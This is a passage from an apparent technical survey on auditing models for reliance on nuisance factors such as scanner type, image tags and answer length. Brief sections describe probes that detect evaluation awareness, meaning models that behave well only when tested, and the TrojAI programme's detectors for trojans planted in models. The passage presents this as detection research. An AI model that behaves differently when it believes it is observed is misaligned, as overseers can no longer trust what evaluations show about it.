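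Adding tests makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. If a model has a 95% chance of passing the test for each of twenty harmless nuisances, and the tests are independent, it passes all twenty only 36% of the time.

A correction is necessary if the auditor wants to publish a list of the nuisances that passed and be 95% confident that every entry is right. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of nuisances, $m$. With no flips, the upper limit for each nuisance becomes

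$$\frac{-\ln(0.05/m)}{N} \approx \frac{3 + \ln m}{N}.$$

For twenty nuisances the limit is $6/N$, so each nuisance needs 600 tests instead of 300. The five scanners in the prostate protocol make ten pairs. If no pair disagreed on any of the 287 slides, the corrected limit for each pair would be about 1.8%.

For up to a few dozen comparisons, *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index* uses Holm's version of the correction, which is less strict after the first test. For much longer lists, it suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries among those that pass. An auditor who uses that method accepts that some of the nuisances that pass may be harmful.

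### Positive and negative controls

Confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for a faulty audit. If a software error leaves the scanner setting unchanged, 3,000 tests will produce no flipped predictions for any model. The auditor can detect this by running the same audit on a positive control, a model known to depend on the scanner setting. If the audit finds no effect in that model either, a near-zero result for the hospital's model is not evidence that it ignores the setting.

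The control should depend on the nuisance about as strongly as the margin allows, because an audit that detects a large effect may still miss a modest one. A simple way to build one is to wrap the hospital's model in a program that adds a small multiple of the scanner setting to the score, with the multiple chosen to push the flip rate just above the margin. This control checks the sampling and the calculations, but not whether an edited image looks like one from the other scanner, since the program reads the setting directly. To check the edited images, the auditor needs a network trained to use the scanner's effect on the pixels, as in studies that use planted shortcuts.

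A few successful controls are also limited evidence. If an audit detects the dependence in all ten control models, the calculation behind $3/N$ still allows a miss rate of up to 26%.

A negative control is a model that cannot use the nuisance, and it reveals false alarms. Suppose the auditor imitates another scanner with editing software that also blurs fracture lines. A model that uses only the bone will change its output, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model depends on the scanner.

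Running the same input twice is another useful negative control when the model's output is partly random. If a language model changes its answer 4% of the time when the input stays the same and 5% of the time when the nuisance changes, most of the flips are due to chance. The rule of three no longer applies, and the auditor has to estimate the difference between two rates, which takes many more tests.

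### Noise and cost in large analyses

In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) had to distinguish small effects from noise for thousands of inputs. They studied neural networks on analog chips, which store each weight with a slight error, to find which weights needed the most precise programming. One network, which detects bright spots in satellite images, has 10,696 weights. With 50,000 samples, the standard method would have required about 535 million runs. It also requires setting each weight to chosen values, which the hardware does not allow.

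They instead used the same 50,000 random runs for every weight. For each weight, they sorted the runs into 50 bins by the weight's value and compared the variance of the outputs within the bins with the overall variance. If the weight matters by itself, the outputs vary less within a bin than overall. This gives only first-order indices, but processing all the runs took 66 seconds on a laptop.

A true sensitivity index cannot be negative, so negative estimates must come from error. Portone and colleagues used the spread of these negative estimates to measure the noise, and kept only the 209 weights whose estimates were more than four standard deviations above zero, a threshold of 0.00065. An ordinary 5% test would have flagged about 535 weights even if none mattered. As a negative control, the researchers checked the method on artificial functions with a dummy input that had no effect.

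The same noise can make estimates of small effects add up to an impossible total. On a test function with 1,000 inputs, the true first-order indices summed to 0.35, but with 1,000 samples the positive estimates summed to 4.37. The threshold brought the sum down to 0.18, so it also discarded about half of the real effect. A weight below the threshold is therefore one whose effect the analysis could not distinguish from zero. If all 10,487 discarded weights in the satellite network had indices just under 0.00065, they would add up to 6.8, so the threshold alone does not limit their combined effect. For nuisances that the auditor can control, redrawing the whole group at once measures their combined effect directly.

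More samples help because the noise in an index whose true value is zero shrinks as $1/N$, while the error in a nonzero index shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Portone and colleagues used 750,000 samples for a network with 174,128 weights that classifies small photographs. The threshold fell to 0.000048, and the indices of 1,205 weights exceeded it.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about the number of samples needed in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme. The programme developed detectors for trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. Its evaluators analysed how sensitive the detectors were to their own settings, so the results do not measure sensitivity to nuisances in an input. They wanted confidence intervals no larger than about 10% of each estimate, but the Sobol' intervals were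 almost always larger. The evaluators judged the method unworkable with the number of samples they could obtain.

The 10% rule is a poor standard for indices near zero because it is relative, so it becomes harder to meet as the index approaches zero. An auditor checking that an effect is small needs a small absolute error. For example, a method based on Fourier analysis with 2,048 samples gave one estimate of 0.00067 with an interval of 0.0204, which is 3,045% of the estimate. Even if the interval extends that far on each side, its upper end is only 0.021, low enough to pass a 5% margin.

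That estimate is also suspicious because the detector had only one setting to vary. Unless the detector's output was partly random, that setting should account for all the variance and have an index of 1. An output that barely varied could explain the discrepancy, as it did for the digit network's impossible mean dimensions.

The evaluators turned to simpler methods, including counts of wrong decisions. They retrained one detector at 128 learning rates and ran each version on 119 models. Of the 15,232 answers, 1,559 were wrong. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that changing the setting flipped the detector's decision. For another detector, varying a noise setting gave 1,024 wrong answers, exactly what would result if the detector misjudged the same eight models at all 128 values.

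## How is a nuisance varied in images, text and internal representations?

Every measure so far requires the auditor to change the nuisance and leave everything else alone. In the running example, the auditor can simply give $n$ a new value. But a real fracture model takes pixels and a language model takes tokens (words or parts of words), and neither has a separate input for the make of a scanner or the length of an answer. The auditor therefore needs an editing operation that changes only the nuisance in an input.

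An edit can leave part of the nuisance in place, as when software copies another scanner's brightness but not its noise. It can also damage the intended content, for example by smoothing away a hairline fracture, or add an artifact, such as a sharp edge around a pasted patch. An incomplete edit usually makes the model look less sensitive to the nuisance than it is, while damage and artifacts usually make it look more sensitive.

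A sham edit helps to detect damage and new traces caused by editing. The auditor runs the whole editing procedure without changing the nuisance, for instance by cutting out a hospital tag and pasting the same tag back. Any change in the output then comes from the editing, and the auditor can compare it with the change that follows a real edit.

### Erasing, pasting and masking

A hospital tag sits in one corner of a radiograph, so the auditor can paste it in or erase it. The auditor has to fill the erased area with something, and the fill can itself be a cue. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, erased random rectangles from photographs and measured the effect on AlexNet, an early image network. The outputs for screens, televisions and monitors had the highest first-order indices, probably because a filled rectangle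 looks like a blank screen.

Pasting a tag onto an untagged radiograph avoids the hole left by erasing an existing tag. The pasted tag has to go where real tags appear, without covering bone, and it needs the same blur and noise as the rest of the image.

Most photographs have no tag, and nobody has listed their spurious cues in advance. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) found such cues and marked where they were. They defined a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. People first judged whether the most important internal units of an adversarially trained network responded to the object or to a spurious cue, a method that Wang and colleagues later extended to all of ImageNet. Across 232 classes, they judged 160 of 1,160 units to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.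 For each unit, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most strongly, and used the regions responsible for the activation as masks. A second group of people checked whether the masks for spurious units still marked the same feature in the images that activated the unit least among the 65, and agreed that they did for 152 of the 160 units.

Singla and Feizi then tested ordinary networks by adding random noise to the masked region. They chose not to black it out because the networks had never trained on images with black holes, so a loss of accuracy might have come from the holes themselves. If $m$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and $z$ is standard normal noise, the altered image is

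$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still see everything in the picture. A standard ResNet-50 recognized drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

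The comparison between regions is useful because both receive the same kind of noise. A larger mask receives more noise in total, but the researchers found similar trends when they equalized the amount. The test can still miss a dependence, because a network that relied only on water would lose no accuracy if it could recognize the water through the noise.

Wang and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, later criticized the noise test because its results change with the strength of the noise and aren't comparable between models. Some networks are trained on noisy images and so tolerate them better. Instead of editing images, Wang and colleagues ranked natural photographs by the strength of their cues. Accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on the images with the weakest cues than on those with the strongest, but this association doesn't show that weaker cues caused the drop.

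Masks also work only when the nuisance is confined to part of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss non-spatial signals, and a scanner's brightness and noise affect the whole radiograph.

### Augmentation strengths as factors

Augmentations are standard alterations, such as rotation and blurring, that developers apply to training images to increase their variety. The auditor can set the strength of each one, so they are convenient factors for a Sobol' analysis. The auditor independently draws a radiograph, a brightness change, a blur and a rotation angle, runs the model on the altered image, and estimates the total indices with Jansen's procedure.

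This makes the factors independent even when the nuisance and the intended input are correlated in the hospital's data, because the auditor chooses each brightness change without regard to the fracture. The radiographs keep their original brightness differences, so the index measures only the effect of the added change.

Kharyuk and colleagues used this approach on AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, three networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how much of the variance in each internal unit's activation came from each augmentation, using one set of five augmentations and another of seven. They also treated the image's class and the order of the augmentations as factors. They included order because rotating an image and then erasing a rectangle gives a different result from doing the reverse. Augmentation order had a low first-order index but a high total index, so it mattered mainly through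 interactions with other factors.

The table shows how often two of the networks were correct when the researchers applied one augmentation at a time.

| Augmentation | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 69.7% |
| Horizontal flip | 56.2% | 69.6% |
| Brightness | 49.6% | 64.0% |
| Rotation | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Erased rectangle | 39.7% | 57.1% |
| Greyscale | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Hue | 33.9% | 55.3% |

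Flipping an image hardly changed accuracy but produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks. Later layers can cancel an internal unit's response to a nuisance, so an auditor should also calculate the index for the final output. The large losses of accuracy from changing colours don't prove that the networks used a shortcut, since colour is a sensible way to recognize a lemon. A loss from erasing a rectangle wouldn't prove it either, because the erased area can contain the whole object.

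Applying seven augmentations at once can produce images unlike any real photograph. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis in which each augmentation had a random on/off switch. An augmentation's strength then depends on its switch. For example, a rotation that is off has an angle of zero. They concluded that this dependence makes Sobol' indices unreliable and used Shapley effects instead. But they grouped each switch with its augmentation's strength, and the groups were independent of each other, so group Sobol' indices would have remained valid.

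The result also depends on how much the nuisance is varied. If two scanners differ by 40 units of brightness, an audit that varies brightness by only 5 units will understate the effect of that difference, and one that varies it by 200 may measure how the model responds to images in which a fracture is no longer visible.

### Rendered scenes and generated edits

An auditor who renders a scene from a three-dimensional model has complete control over it and can change the camera angle or the lighting without changing the object. Singla and Feizi cite 3DB, a 2021 framework that uses photorealistic simulation to debug image models. Errors typically arise because renderings differ from photographs. A network might respond to an odd texture in the rendering and so appear more or less sensitive to pose than it would be with photographs. An auditor who finds an effect in rendered scenes should confirm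 it on a few real photographs of one object taken under different conditions.

Image generators can edit real photographs, for example by moving an otter from water to land. They are the most flexible tool but the hardest to check, because a generator may redraw the whole picture and slightly change the otter's fur, its outline and the noise in the image. An auditor can see that the background changed but can easily miss small changes elsewhere. Language models that rewrite text also make unintended changes, which researchers have measured and partially corrected.

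### Does a reward model respond to quality or to length?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it gives the higher score to the answer a person judged better. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers regardless of their content, the language model will learn to write that way.

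A simple check compares the scores of long and short answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against length for answers to mathematical problems. Standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers, while the average score of the paper's own model hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across lengths. The plot shows an association, because the paper did not change the length of any answer. Longer answers may belong to harder problems or contain more mistakes, in which case a good reward model should score them lower.

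To test functional dependence on length, the auditor has to lengthen an answer and score it again. The added words may be useful detail, repetition or polite filler, and each may affect the score differently, so the effect of length is not well defined until the auditor decides what to add. A language model that does the rewriting will also tend to correct spelling and tidy the layout, even when instructed to change nothing else.

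### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by comparing two rewritten answers instead of a rewritten answer and an original. For an attribute such as length, the procedure is:

1. Label each answer as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Ask the language model to rewrite the result back to the original length.
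4. Score both rewrites and subtract the short version's score from the long version's.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

To see why this helps, suppose the reward is $A(w) + B(\xi)$, where $w$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $\xi$ stands for incidental features such as typos. Take a short answer with incidental features $\xi$, and let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be the features after the first and second rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives

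$$A(1) - A(0) + B(\xi') - B(\xi).$$

The last two terms are an error, since the rewrite has fewer typos than the original. Comparing the two rewrites gives

$$A(1) - A(0) + B(\xi') - B(\xi'').$$

Both rewrites have been through the same language model, so the last two terms now cancel on average.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and used GPT-4o to rewrite them. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero.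 Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

A second rewrite makes a large difference to the estimated effect of length. Reber and colleagues report the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, before and after rewriting. One answer, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. Lengthening it raised the score to 0.174, but shortening the longer version lowered the score only to 0.163, so most of the gain came from something other than length. Over all eight answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two, though eight answers are too few to distinguish 0.002 from zero.

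On larger samples, the researchers found that comparing long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One developer had designed a reward model to reduce this and other biases. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have penalized complexity instead.

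That conclusion depends on how far the second rewrite restores the original length. If a language model lengthens an answer from 50 words to 200 and then shortens it only to 150, RATE measures the effect of adding 50 words instead of 150. The auditor should therefore report the average lengths of both rewrites along with the effect.

The cancellation also needs two assumptions. The first is that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, which is doubtful for length, because lengthening adds material and shortening removes it. The second is that the reward is a sum with no interaction between the incidental features and the rest of the answer. This excludes the kind of effect that the scanner has in the running example.

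Even under these assumptions, RATE estimates an average effect, which could be zero for a reward model that favours length in answers about history and penalizes it in answers about arithmetic. Squaring the score differences before averaging them, as Jansen's estimator does, would keep these opposite effects from cancelling, but the result would also include the random side effects of rewriting. An auditor could estimate that noise by independently rewriting an answer to the same length twice and comparing the scores.

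Some attributes don't suit a given text. When the researchers asked the language model to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about folding them to be "annoyingly the same size". More specific instructions can hold a second nuisance, such as length, fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes a prompt for making vague answers precise at roughly the same length, by covering one aspect in more depth instead of mentioning many.

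The method applies to any system that scores text, including a language model asked to judge answers. Reber and colleagues note that it extends to systems that compare two answers. In principle, it could also correct for errors introduced by editing images. An auditor could make a radiograph look like one from another scanner, convert it back, and compare the model's outputs for the two converted images.

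### Surface edits during training

Fixed rules make smaller and more predictable changes than a language model does. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used simple substitutions to neutralize formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in the chosen answer of each training pair. They discarded edits that strayed too far from the original or, in mathematics and code, changed details such as numbers. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and $m_k$ is the margin after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the sensitivity score for a pair is

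$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[m_k < 0].$$

The first term is the average shift in the margin. The second, weighted by $\mu$, is the share of edits after which the reward model ranks the rejected answer higher. Liu and colleagues call these preference flips, but the formula also counts pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the edit. An audit should count only the pairs whose order changes.

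They recalculated the score throughout training and gave less weight to pairs with high sensitivity. This improved results on the hard section of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality. With standard training, a reward model built on Qwen3-4B ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model favoured the worse answer more often than chance. Reweighting raised the hard score only to chance level, 50.0%, and left the easy score at 91.1%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the hard score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

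The hard score fell to 38.5% when Liu and colleagues calculated the scores once, before training, and kept them fixed. They attribute this to the model not yet having developed the shortcuts that the scores were meant to detect. An auditor should test the finished model, because an earlier version may depend on different things.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the cue in place. They also assign zero sensitivity to any pair for which the rules produce no valid edit. This default is reasonable for training because it leaves the pair's weight unchanged, but an audit should report such pairs as untested.

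### Probes that follow the format

Researchers also use probes to monitor language models for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A probe that detects this ability would help identify models that behave well only when tested. But tests often use fixed formats such as multiple-choice questions, so a probe can score well by detecting the format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated format from context by rewriting ordinary user requests in benchmark format. A standard probe classified 94.5% of these requests as tests. The researchers trained another probe on data where format and context were uncorrelated. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and still recognized all the tests written in a casual style.

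The first result is strong evidence that the standard probe depended on format. But a person might also take a multiple-choice question for a test, and a rewritten request is labeled "ordinary use" because of where it came from, regardless of how it now looks. Whether format is a nuisance depends on the probe's purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a model treats a prompt as a test might accept format as legitimate evidence.

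*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple classifiers that use only the prompt's length or its special tokens, and with probes that have random directions. If length alone predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything other than length. This check takes little work, but a probe could beat the length classifier and still respond to length, so the auditor also has to vary the prompt length.

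### Concept activation vectors

An auditor can also keep the input fixed and change the network's activations. This requires a direction that represents the nuisance, called a concept activation vector. To find one for a scanner, the auditor collects a set of radiographs from that scanner and a comparison set, records one layer's activations for both, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the scanner's side. Some researchers instead use the difference between the two sets' average activations, as in the 2025 evaluation-awareness probes.

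Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations and let $g_k$ be the rest of the network, up to the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of that logit to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) summarizes this over a set of inputs from class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of those inputs for which $S_k(x)$ is positive, so it measures only how often a small step in the concept's direction would raise the logit. Analysts usually repeat the procedure with vectors fitted to random sets of images and look for a clear difference between the two sets of scores.

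The TCAV score counts only signs, so it does not measure how strongly the output responds. Suppose a layer contains the three inputs of the running example as separate activations, and the concept vector points along $n$. For $f = s + 0.001n$, the derivative is 0.001 everywhere, so the score is 1 although the effect is negligible. For $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, the derivative is $0.5c$, which is positive for half the patients, so the score is 0.5. This is about the average for random directions, although the scanner setting has a total index of 0.2. Averaging $S_k(x)^2$ instead gives 0.25, the same as the DGSM for $n$.

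A concept vector can also combine the nuisance with whatever accompanies it in the example images. Suppose images from one scanner have a scanner activation $n$ that is 2 higher on average and, because that scanner is in the emergency department, a fracture signal $s$ that is 1 higher. The concept vector, computed as the difference in averages, points in the direction $(1, 2)$ for $(s, n)$. A model that outputs $s$ and ignores the scanner has a positive derivative along this vector for every image, so its TCAV score for the scanner is 1. If the auditor chooses images with the same average fracture signal from both scanners, the direction becomes $(0, 1)$ and the derivative is zero. The paired training that corrected the evaluation-awareness probe works the same way.

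A derivative describes only a small step, so saturation can hide an effect inside the network as well as at its input. The auditor can make a realistic change by giving one image the scanner component of another:

$$h' = h(x_1) + \big[v \cdot \big(h(x_2) - h(x_1)\big)\big]\,v$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h'$, and the auditor records the change in the output. There may be no real image that produces these activations, so the objection to impossible inputs applies here too. A change in the output shows that the later layers depend on that direction, but whether the direction represents the scanner depends on how well the auditor chose the example images.

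## How well do these checks find shortcuts planted on purpose?

When a saliency map or a concept vector shows no dependence on a hospital tag, the network may really ignore the tag, or the method may have missed the dependence. With an ordinary network, nobody knows which is true. To evaluate a method, researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding an artifact to the training images of one class, and they confirm that the network has learned to use it. This network is a positive control for the method. A network trained without the artifact is the negative control and shows how often the method raises false alarms.

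### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues planted three artifacts in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artifacts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Networks had to sort the hand radiographs into five stages of child development, and the artifact appeared on images from the pre-puberty class.

To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that had no artifact and that the network did not assign to the artifact's class $j$. They added the artifact and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$:

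$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction with the artifact} = j \,\big|\, \text{prediction without it} \neq j\big)$$

This score is itself a sensitivity test by intervention, and it counts only flips toward one class. Networks that scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts counted as "spurious", and those that scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class counted as "normal".

A network that scores 0.5 fits neither label, so the benchmark covers only networks that depend on the tag very strongly or little to not at all. The score also counts only changed decisions, so a network labeled "normal" could still become more confident when the tag appears.

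### Saliency maps on planted artifacts

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of saliency map: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through the ReLU units.

They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They used it to define three measures of reliability:

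- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. It should be high.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of images without the artifact. If it is high, a user who doesn't know about the artifact has nothing to notice.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of images with the artifact. It should be low, because only one of the networks uses the artifact. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

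These are some of the results for hand radiographs:

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided backprop., tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backprop., blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they missed the blur even though the network depended on it just as heavily. This suggests that they may also miss scanner effects, which usually spread across the image as blur does.

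False alarms are just as serious. A saliency map is useful only if it looks different when the network ignores the tag, and the differences were small. For knee radiographs, SmoothGrad's similarity to the ideal map was 0.49 for networks that used the tag and 0.48 for normal networks, which did not. For dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal map better (0.76) than those of networks that used the tag (0.71). Some of these alarms may not be entirely false, since the tag could affect a normal network's score without changing the predicted class.

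Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The guided backpropagation results clearly support this, because the two networks' maps of ordinary images looked nearly the same. With the other methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But this difference need not indicate a shortcut, because two normal networks trained separately can also produce different maps. Nor can a map of an untagged image highlight a tag.

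### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, which measures how often a small step toward a concept raises a class's score, did better in one respect. It identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, without raising false alarms for normal networks, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it.

A test limited to six legitimate concepts, all regions of the hand, found no statistically significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. This makes sense because a network can learn to respond to a tag without changing its response to the wrist.

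They also tried influence functions, which rank the training images by how much they affect the loss on a test image. When the test image had the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, so a user who knew what to look for could find the shortcut. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose when the network used the shortcut, which could make a defective network look more trustworthy.

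The ACE method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested, and its segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

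| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious network a median rating below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the network. However, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV results gave the spurious network a median rating one point lower than the normal network's, with or without a warning. People who saw the influential training images were equally lukewarm about both networks.

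The methods therefore work best when the user already suspects a particular visible artifact. But that user can test the network more directly by adding the artifact to some images, as the researchers did to calculate the spurious score.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

An auditor cannot paste a patient's age or sex into a scan, so methods that work from labelled examples still have a use. Their usual weakness is that correlated factors get credit for each other's effects. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to correct this by analysing all the suspected factors, which they call concepts, together with the outcome that the network predicts. The procedure is:

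1. Label a few hundred held-out images with every concept and the outcome. Run the network and record one layer's activations. Rescale every variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the concepts and the weighted sum of the activations that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. From each set of variables, subtract what its own weighted sum explains. Repeat step 2 on the remainder until a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
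4. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that the activation sum accounts for, and how much of that share the concepts explain.
5. Divide the explained share among the concepts. Add them to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight, and credit each with only the variance that it explains beyond those already added.
6. Total each concept's credit over all the pairs. The variance left over is the unexplained share.

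For each layer, the credits and the unexplained share add up to 1. The list includes the outcome as a stand-in for whatever legitimate evidence the network uses, because nobody has labelled that evidence separately.

Step 5 determines what happens when concepts are correlated. A first-order index gives the variance that two inputs share to both of them, a conditional total index gives it to neither, and a Shapley effect splits it equally. ICON gives it all to the concept with the larger weight. The earlier model outputs the signal $s$ and ignores a scanner setting $n$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $s$. If the auditor has labelled both, $s$ enters the regression first and correctly gets all the credit, while $n$ gets none.

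But the auditor usually has only a diagnosis, which may be a poor measure of the signal. Suppose the diagnosis correlates at 0.7 with $s$ and is related to the scanner only through $s$. The model's output then correlates at 0.9 with the scanner setting and 0.7 with the diagnosis, so the scanner enters first. ICON attributes 0.81 of the variance to the scanner and only 0.03 to the diagnosis, although the model never uses the scanner.

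### Errors on simulated images

To measure ICON's accuracy, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes and let them control what caused what. One image attribute was the true signal. Of the 100 concepts, two were confounders that affected both the image and the outcome, 13 affected only the image, and 85 had no effect on the image. The true importance of those 85 was therefore zero, but 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did affect the image.

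They compared ICON with linear probes, two versions of concept activation vectors and four standard regression measures. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts. The error is the share of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong variables, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
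| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternative at the last two layers was partial $R^2$, the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out of a regression. At the layer before the logit, it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's error, which levelled off at about 250 images. ICON is therefore most useful when labels are scarce and the auditor wants to know what a hidden layer contains. The output matters most for a nuisance check, and an ordinary regression did as well as ICON there.

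Probes overstated the importance of an irrelevant concept when it was correlated with a real one, as one would expect from a method that tests one concept at a time. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's measured importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

ICON's designers also ran this comparison and chose its simulation and error measure. They acknowledge that probe and concept-vector scores are not shares of variance, so part of those methods' error comes from the difference in scale. An independent test could rank the methods differently.

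Their ground truth also omits interactions, because they define a concept's true importance as its first-order index. In the running example, $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, that index is zero for the scanner setting $n$, so a method that detected the dependence on $n$ would score worse for it. If the auditor had labels for all three inputs, ICON would attribute 0.8 of the variance to $s$ and leave 0.2 unexplained. That 0.2 comes entirely from the interaction between the scanner and the context, but ICON would not show this.

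### Artifacts that the network had never seen

Rane and colleagues next used photographs from ISIC 2019, a skin-cancer dataset. They trained ten networks, inserting the outline of a microscope lens into a different percentage of the melanoma images for each, from 0% to 90%. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more its presence improved accuracy, from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%. In the logits, the share of importance that ICON assigned to the lens rose from about zero to 43%.

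They then tested for false alarms with the network trained on images without the lens. They changed only the audit images, raising the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time, but the probe's figure rose to as much as 12%, and both concept-vector scores stayed high.

In another test, they took images that already had the lens, added a timestamp that no network had seen in training, and audited a network that did use the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. One type of concept vector gave it about 9%, and the other gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set. An auditor who relied on the concept-vector scores could spend a lot of effort correcting a shortcut that didn't exist.

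Rane and colleagues assume that the lens artifact's true importance is zero because the network could not have learned to use an artifact missing from its training data. This rules out a learned shortcut, but the unfamiliar dark border could still change the network's output. Adding the border to clean images and recording the change in the network's score would show whether it does.

These tests also leave out the case in which ICON would flag a scanner that the network doesn't use. The researchers chose which images got the lens by diagnosis, so the lens could hardly track the score of a network unaffected by it better than the diagnosis did. In the simulation, the confounders were independent of the true signal. A real hospital's scanner, however, may be closely related to how severe a fracture looks, while the label only records whether there is one.

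### Two brain-imaging models

Nobody knows in advance which real shortcuts a network has learned, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results by other means. They trained two networks on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and audited each with 30 concepts.

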